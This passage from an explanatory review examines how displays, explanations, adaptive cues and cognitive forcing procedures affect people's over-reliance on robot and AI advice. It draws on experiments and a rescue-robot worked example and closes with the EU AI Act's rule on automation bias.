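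Operators can also learn in advance which conditions make a robot unreliable. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Talone in which some participants learned during training how certain materials in the environment affected a robot's ability to detect objects. These participants were more likely to rely on the robot appropriately, for example by agreeing with its reports in places without those materials. This knowledge helps people judge when to rely on a robot, though not which individual reports are wrong.

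### Plans, reasons and projected outcomes

Much of the research on what to show operators uses a model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, which has three levels. At the first level, the display shows the machine's goal and proposed action. The second level adds the reasons for that action, and the third adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain it is. For example, a rescue robot's display might show at the first level that the robot plans to take the east corridor. The second level would add that the west corridor is blocked, and the third that the robot should arrive in four minutes unless it meets more rubble.

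In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of transparency with people who directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan. On three of the eight missions at each level, outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted, made the agent's recommendation wrong. Participants performed better as transparency increased, without taking longer or having a higher workload. They also trusted the agent more, which is a doubtful benefit when it is wrong so often.

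The improvement could have come from accepting more correct advice, rejecting more incorrect advice, or both. But when an agent is right on only five missions out of eight, accepting ten percentage points more of its advice indiscriminately would raise accuracy by just 2.5 points. A substantial improvement would therefore be hard to explain by persuasion alone. This makes the result better evidence that participants could tell correct advice from incorrect advice than the same improvement would be with a very reliable agent.

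Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues analysed the two rates separately in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). For each of 120 missions, 193 people, mostly students, chose between two uncrewed vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and hazards such as thunderstorms along the route. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and displayed its scores for both. The more transparent version also showed which hazards the aid had taken into account and how much each had changed the score. The aid recommended the better vehicle on 65% of missions for some participants and on 90% for others.

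Greater transparency raised the rate of correct acceptance from 88% to 94% and did not detectably change the rate of correct rejection. Participants also made correct decisions faster, in an average of 13.5 seconds instead of 18. They seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, because they handled good advice better without accepting noticeably more bad advice. Some of the improvement may have been in understanding rather than choice, since an acceptance counted as correct only if the participant also judged correctly whether the aid's information was accurate.

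When the aid was 90% reliable, the more transparent display did not reduce over-reliance. Participants rejected 65% of the aid's wrong recommendations with that display and 67% with the less transparent one, even though the more transparent display let them find an omitted hazard by comparing the symbols above the scores with those on the map.

Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the information when the aid was usually right. This fits the attention account, but the experiment did not record where participants looked. They may instead have seen the evidence and misunderstood it. It is also hard to measure how well people catch a reliable aid's errors, because each participant in the 90% group received at most 12 wrong recommendations.

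More information can undo the benefit of a display. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, asked people to supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent suggested route changes. In their first experiment, participants had information only about the current route. Showing them the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding information that created ambiguity made them more complacent again and reduced their performance.

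In a second experiment, where participants had information about both the current route and the suggested alternative, the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Wright and colleagues suggest that individual differences may matter more than the agent's reasoning when operators know more about the situation. Perhaps participants had less use for the agent's reasoning because they could compare the routes themselves.

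Transparency can also increase people's reported trust in a machine without changing how they use it. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, teams of two people worked with a software agent. Participants reported more trust when the agent explained itself or performed better, but neither change detectably affected how many of its suggestions they accepted. One possible reason is that they relied partly on each other.

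### Cues that appear when someone relies too much

A display that is always visible becomes easy to ignore, and monitoring it takes effort. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested cues that appear only when a person seems to be relying on a machine too much. Their system counts a choice as over-trust if someone hands a task to the machine when they are more likely to succeed themselves. It gives a cue if the person also made such a choice on at least one of the previous two opportunities.

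Participants in an online experiment flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road automatically or examine a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a thunderstorm. The researchers told participants that people examining the photographs were right roughly 75% of the time, but those who did so during the later part of the storm were right 86% to 90% of the time.

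An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. Participants who received no other cue inspected 15% of the sites themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, an increase that was not statistically significant. The indicator was not enough to make most people switch to manual inspection, even when thunder and poor visibility reinforced it. However, the experiment cannot show that the indicator had no effect, because every group had it.

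The other four groups each received a different cue just after they chose automatic inspection: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The written message worked best. People who saw it inspected 63% of the sites themselves in the later part of the storm, compared with 37% to 42% for the other cues. As people changed their behaviour, the share of the group triggering the message fell from 45% at the tenth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth. Okamura and Yamada think the message was more effective because it referred to the choice the person had just made, whereas the other cues were only general warnings.

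The group with the written message also distinguished potholes from intact road better than the group with no cue (a sensitivity of 0.92 against 0.38, on an index where 0 means guessing). This index measures the combined performance of the person and the drone, not how well people separated the drone's right answers from its wrong ones. They could not do this because they chose the method of inspection before seeing an answer. The cue helped them recognise when they should do the work themselves.

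Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written message and 60% without a cue. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, but the gap is about what one would expect. If people are right 88% of the time by themselves and 50% of the time with the drone, raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should raise accuracy from about 58% to 74%. The experiment may have been too small to detect the improvement reliably. It also left out 78 of the original 194 participants, who flew off course and ran out of time, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would otherwise have evened out.

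A harder problem is that the software has to detect when the machine is worse than the person. In the experiment, the researchers controlled the drone's reliability and could assume that people would do better in the storm. A real drone might not detect that its inspections had become unreliable, and would then give no cue. If it could detect that they were no better than chance, it would often be simpler to turn automatic inspection off.

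The cue is also a recommendation, and someone who switches to manual inspection whenever it appears may be relying on it as uncritically as they relied on the drone. The experiment did not include false cues, so it did not test whether people would notice one.

Other systems try to predict how a person will respond to a cue before showing it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, which estimates how likely someone is to rely on a machine with and without a confidence display, then compares the two estimates to decide whether to show it. This could spare operators information that would not change their behaviour, but it depends on accurate estimates of both the machine's ability and the person's.

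### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation of why a system reached an answer can affect checking in two ways. If it makes an error easier to see, it reduces the time or effort a check takes (*c* in the checking threshold) or raises the chance that the check succeeds (*d*). If it only makes the answer sound convincing, it lowers people's estimate of the probability of error (*p*) without changing the real probability.

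In the first section's example, inspecting a picture took 5 seconds, which was not worthwhile when the victim detector was wrong on only 0.5% of its marks. Suppose the robot outlines the part of the picture it has identified as a person, and the operator can now see in 1 second whether the outlined shape is a coat. The check still saves 2 seconds on average, more than it takes, so it is now worthwhile. A line of text such as "upright shape with human proportions" would not make the coat easier to recognise, and it might lead the operator not to look.

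The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. In the first experiment, 340 people received an AI's suggestion about which of four exits was correct. For half of them, the screen also highlighted the AI's path through the maze. The AI was right 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

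The highlighted path made no notable difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Checking a highlighted path for walls is much quicker than solving a maze that size, while in a small maze people can find the exit almost as easily without help. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help in the medium-sized mazes too, so it may need to save people a lot of time before it changes their behaviour.

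Over-reliance also depended on how easy the explanation was to check. The researchers varied this by replacing the highlighted path with a list of directions, which is harder to follow, or by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, which makes a mistake more obvious. In a final experiment, they measured how much money explanations were worth to 76 participants. Participants valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

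This account also helps explain why explanations did not reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation only listed ingredients, so they still had to estimate the calories in each and add them up.

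Even so, the mazes were an unusually favourable test. The explanations reliably exposed the AI's mistakes, because a path through a wall cannot be right. A robot that has mistaken a coat for a person may give reasons that would apply equally well to a real person. The experiments show that people use easy checks when explanations provide them, but they do not show that explanations usually provide such checks.

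A good deal of evidence suggests that some explanations merely persuade. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several forms of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce excessive reliance on automated advice and sometimes increased it, but they helped people finish sooner. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which explanations with no useful content increased trust, and a study in which showing people how a model worked made them less likely to notice its large errors. They also cite a meta-analysis that found explanations added no benefit beyond that of having the AI's answer. In the medication study described earlier, an explanation had no detectable effect on how many people chose the robot's time.

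These findings are compatible with the maze experiments if the effect of an explanation depends on whether it exposes an error, rather than on how much it reveals about the system. An operator can use an outline on a camera picture to check a robot's claim against what the camera shows. A list of the features that most influenced the robot's decision describes how the software works, but it may look the same even when the claim is false.

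### Richer displays and greater agreement

A preregistered experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows how a display can raise accuracy without improving people's judgement. The experiment concerned used cars, not robots. The 240 participants, all non-professionals, looked at photographs and specifications of 16 cars and decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. An AI model provided an assessment of every price, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right on exactly 75% of them, measured against the verdicts of three car experts.

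Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, or explanations in ordinary language, or both.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
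| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Across all four groups, people overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of trials. The advice was wrong in 25% of trials, so they followed about 61% of the wrong advice. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials, so their interventions introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right in 75% of trials, which is higher than the average of every group.

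Participants with the richest display made more correct decisions than those with the plainest, but greater agreement with the AI can explain almost all of the improvement. They accepted 74.1% of its advice, compared with 64.9%. If that increase of 9.2 percentage points had been indiscriminate, accuracy would have risen by 4.6 points, and it rose by 5.1. The index of sensitivity from the first section, *A′*, barely changed, rising from about 0.61 to 0.63.

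With both versions of the display combined, explanations led people to accept more right advice. People also rejected a smaller share of wrong advice, but this drop was not statistically significant. Separate verdicts significantly increased the acceptance of both right and wrong advice. Neither effect is good evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80%, but reduced the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. Showing them made almost no difference when they disagreed. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice.

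A robot that reports separate results from its camera and its heat sensor could mislead a rescue operator in a similar way. Two different sensors usually provide better confirmation than one model consulted twice, so the operator would often be right to take their agreement seriously. But a coat draped over a warm radiator could cause both sensors to indicate a person who isn't there. To judge how much to trust their agreement, the operator needs to know how often both sensors are wrong together.

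The experiment is a limited guide to such cases. Disagreement between the verdicts did not predict errors, so the experiment could not show whether people would learn to use disagreement that did. Participants also received no feedback to learn from. They earned a fixed fee regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to check. A person buying a car, or an operator sending a team into a building, has more at stake and might examine the evidence more carefully.

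Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about the reliability of the advice. This would remove the explicit display of agreement that made people less critical. But the reassurance might soon return, because operators who know that the system reports conflicts will learn to interpret no report as agreement.

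## Procedures that make people decide before they accept

A display can help only if the operator thinks about it. Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, change when people see the information or what they have to do before they can accept a recommendation, but not the information itself. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses in which a doctor has to rule out another diagnosis.

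### Deciding first, asking and waiting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose something similar in flavour to replace it. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures to support them. On a quarter of the meals, it picked the wrong ingredient as the main source of carbohydrates.

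In one design, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Of the other participants, some had no AI and the rest saw the suggestion immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
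|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, where the AI was right (calculated from the first two rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Where the AI was wrong, people who had to think first still did much worse than people with no AI. The fall from 64% to 48% comes from the more favourable of two measures. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole decision, including the replacement, the share who followed the AI's wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

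Overall accuracy hardly changed, because participants seem to have lost about five percentage points on the meals where the AI was right. They still got better at telling good advice from bad. If a correct answer when the AI was right counts as accepting its advice, the index *A′* rises from about 0.58 to 0.66, a larger improvement than the richest display produced in the used-car experiment. But good advice was three times as common as bad, so the small loss on good advice nearly cancelled out the larger gain on bad advice. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. These calculations use rounded averages, and the five-point loss could be due to chance.

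The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding first works better than waiting. They may also work for different reasons. Some people with the button may never have asked for the suggestion, in which case they avoided bad advice without having to recognise it.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but these differences were not significant. The abstract's claim that people gave the worst ratings to the most effective designs is based on correlations, in which participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. People who noticed the AI's mistakes would be expected to rate it lower whichever design they used.

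Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who enjoy it less. The share who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy it more and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing designs mostly help people who already like to think. The evidence for this is weak, since the share who found the right ingredient rose by similar amounts in both groups (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). The first group improved more than the second mainly in choosing the replacement as well.

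### Later experiments

Later results have been mixed. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a document and then wrote a reply. Those who wrote their own version first used less of the AI's text, but the AI's errors still harmed the quality of their work. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who answered reflective questions about an AI's advice still tended to follow it when it was wrong. However, *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate.

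Holding back information to make people think can be worse than giving it to them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected short texts. People who saw part of an explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, but a full explanation worked better still. In both tasks, as with the mazes described earlier, a full explanation probably made the answer easy to check.

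The drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues come closest to testing whether deciding first reduces over-reliance on a robot. Participants answered before hearing the robot, but still often changed their answers to match the robot's. No group heard the robot first, so participants might have followed it even more often if they had not already answered. But recording a judgement first does not protect people who are unsure of it and believe that the robot knows better. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, lists as an open question how robots could add friction to prevent blind reliance without becoming harder to use.

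### Preselected items and the order of a list

When a screen preselects one of several options, the operator can approve it without comparing it with the others. Removing the preselection adds one tap. This change should matter most when few people would choose the preselected option on their own, as with the non-donor default in the organ donation experiment.

However, requiring an extra tap does not make operators look at the options. An operator in a hurry can tap the first item on the list and press "send", and that item then acts as the default, as the preselected item did.

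Shuffling the list is one response, but it discards the useful information in the ranking. Suppose the picture an operator needs is at position 2.5 on average in a ranked list of ten, and each picture takes 5 seconds to inspect. An operator who works down the list reaches it after an average of 12.5 seconds. If the software shuffles the list, the average rises to 27.5 seconds, and the operator judges each picture no better than before.

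Shuffling makes more sense for near-ties. If the detector gives three marks confidences of 81%, 80% and 79%, their order means almost nothing, so the software can shuffle them and lose little information. It should shuffle them only once, because an operator could easily tap the wrong picture if the list moved.

Otherwise, it is better to state what the order means. A heading such as "sorted by detector confidence, not urgency" takes about two seconds to read and corrects the assumption that items are ranked by urgency.

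### Requiring a reason or a look

An interface can also ask people to justify their approval. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. For each of five tasks, the AI produced a plan and a draft, and three of the five contained deliberate errors. Before the final review, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

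The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the "what if" group accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in over-reliance. Neither group differed detectably from the people who were asked no questions, so the paper's conclusion that examining assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

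A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between participants, reverses two of the raw results. In it, people who examined assumptions were less likely to judge the drafts accurately than people given no questions, and faulty drafts were easier to judge than sound ones. One possible explanation is that accurate answers were coded as inaccurate in the model.

Questions may change what people do next before they change what they believe. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a study of police professionals that did not involve machine advice, short prompts to look for evidence that would prove them wrong did not directly reduce bias, but they made the investigative steps participants proposed more objective. A prompt would be useful if it led a rescue operator to propose turning the robot round and photographing the coat from the other side, even if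 the operator still believed the coat was a person.

Requiring people to check the evidence works only if they cannot complete the step without looking. In Skitka's flight task, the word "Verify" beside each recommendation made no detectable difference, and a box labelled "I have checked the picture" would probably do little more. Tapping the person's head or hand in the picture is harder to do without looking. The tap also leaves a record of what the operator thought they saw, which a supervisor can use to distinguish an operator who misread the picture from one who never opened it.

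### Practice with deliberate failures

A rescue service could apply the Berlin finding about failures in training by running exercises in which the detector marks objects as people, such as a coat over a chair or a shop dummy under a table. The exercises should also include real people whom the detector has not marked, so that operators practise searching without a prompt. Forewarning alone did not improve this kind of searching in Skitka's experiment.

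Planted errors also let a supervisor measure how well operators catch mistakes, which is seldom possible on real missions because real mistakes are rare. The estimates are rough. An operator who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a long-run catch rate from about 46% to 88%.

Too many failures in training could make operators trust the marks too little. If a fifth of the marks are false in training but only one in a hundred is false in the field, operators may spend time on checks that are not worth making, or reject marks that show real victims. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling operators the real error rate after the exercise. None of the studies described here tested how long the effect of such practice lasts with robots, or how often operators need to repeat it.

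### Editing a robot's plan

Operators who can change a plan have a reason to examine it. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested an editable plan with 35 people and a pair of robot arms. Participants typed an instruction such as "clean up the table by putting everything in the box", and a language model turned it into a sequence of robot actions. Before running the sequence on the real arms, participants could watch it in a physics simulation, which might show, for example, that a bowl would miss the box.

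Each participant did the same task with three versions of the interface. One hid the plan, one showed only its main steps, and one let people open each step, change its details and replay it. Participants felt more in control with the editable plan than with the hidden one (3.50 against 3.15) and found the system more transparent. Neither rating differed significantly between the editable plan and the view-only plan.

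Participants also rated their task load higher with the editable plan (37.9) than with the view-only plan (29.9), but the difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three tasks. One participant who did that task said the editing seemed unnecessary because the positions were already right.

People revised their plans an average of 6.9 times with the editable version, compared with 3.8 times with the view-only version. They also ran more simulations with the editable version, but did not complete the tasks more successfully. The extra revisions could mean that they checked the plan more carefully, or that they needed more attempts to get what they wanted.

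Schroder and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted wrong plans, so a stronger sense of control is not evidence of less over-reliance. It could increase over-reliance if people who have adjusted one step feel they have approved the rest. Researchers could test this directly by planting an error in a step that participants have no reason to edit and counting how many run the plan anyway.

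### A list of ten possible victims

This example, with illustrative numbers, shows how a designer might choose among these procedures. A robot has searched a building and listed ten possible victims, sorted by the detector's confidence. The first item is already selected, and one press of "send" directs the team there. In 10% of missions, the first item is not a person, and going there wastes 500 seconds. Operators catch 30% of these errors because some look at the picture anyway.

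A redesigned screen makes four changes.

| Change | Extra time | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is preselected | 1 second | Pressing "send" without having chosen a destination |
| A heading states "sorted by detector confidence, not urgency" | 2 seconds | Taking the first item for the most urgent |
| The operator taps the person in the chosen picture before "send" works | 3 seconds | Confirming a coat without looking at it |
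| The operator judges three pictures before the marks and ranking appear | 15 seconds | Seeing a person because the robot has marked one |

If the first three changes raise the share of false marks that operators catch from 30% to 60%, they save an average of 0.10 × 0.30 × 500 = 15 seconds per mission and add 6, so they are worth making. If the fourth raises the share from 60% to 80%, it saves another 10 seconds but adds 15, so on these numbers the team is better off without it.

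The fourth change, judging the pictures first, becomes worthwhile if the software asks for it only on low-confidence marks. If 30% of those marks are false, this step saves 30 seconds on the missions where they appear and still takes 15. This depends on the confidence figures being accurate enough to pick out the doubtful marks.

None of the four changes can reveal a victim who is not on the list. To find one, the operator has to look through the camera views of unmarked rooms. This might take a minute, but the operator can do it once the team is on its way, when it won't delay anyone.

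### Delay, habit and good advice

In 90% of these missions, a real person is at the first location, waiting while the operator uses the screen. For someone who cannot breathe, even 6 seconds may matter. The calculation above gives every second equal weight, so it could favor a short delay for many people over a long delay for a few, even when only the short delay would be fatal.

The operator can often check while something else is happening. If the team needs a minute to put on breathing apparatus, 21 seconds of checks cause no delay. The team can also set off towards the first mark while the operator examines the picture, and the operator can call them back if it shows a coat. This is management by exception, and it is reasonable here because a team ten metres down a corridor can turn round. It would be much less reasonable for an irreversible action, such as cutting through a load-bearing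 wall.

People may also reject good advice. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. Recording a judgement first might make this worse, because people can become attached to an answer they have committed to. Let *Δd* be the increase in the share of wrong recommendations that people catch, *Δf* the increase in the share of right ones that they reject, and *w* the extra time. If both kinds of mistake cause the same loss *L*, a forcing design is worthwhile when

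*p* × *Δd* × *L* > *w* + (1 − *p*) × *Δf* × *L*.

If judging pictures first made the rescue operator reject 5% more of the real victims, about the loss implied by the meal experiment, it would waste an average of 0.90 × 0.05 × 500 = 22.5 seconds. That is more than the 10 seconds it saves, even before counting the time spent judging the pictures. Higher stakes do not solve the problem, because *L* appears on both sides of the comparison. It would be better for a disagreement to trigger a second look, perhaps by a colleague or from another camera angle, than for the operator's first answer to remove the mark.

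Confirmations can also become a habit. *Who Does What?* notes that some research found that forcing designs worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. An operator who taps a head in 200 pictures a day, and finds a person in every one, may start tapping any round shape. The experiments could hardly have detected this, since the meal study took participants 15 minutes on average. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which would also give a habit less opportunity to form.

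Whether people tolerate the extra work probably depends on the job. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that professionals in fields such as healthcare may accept some friction, while consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. If he is right, a rescue service could require its operators to tap the picture, but people would soon stop using a household robot that questioned every instruction.

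### The European rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls "automation bias". These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I. The article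 does not prescribe any of the procedures described above, so a provider might try to address automation bias with a warning in the manual. That would probably leave much of the problem in place, as forewarning did for Skitka's students.
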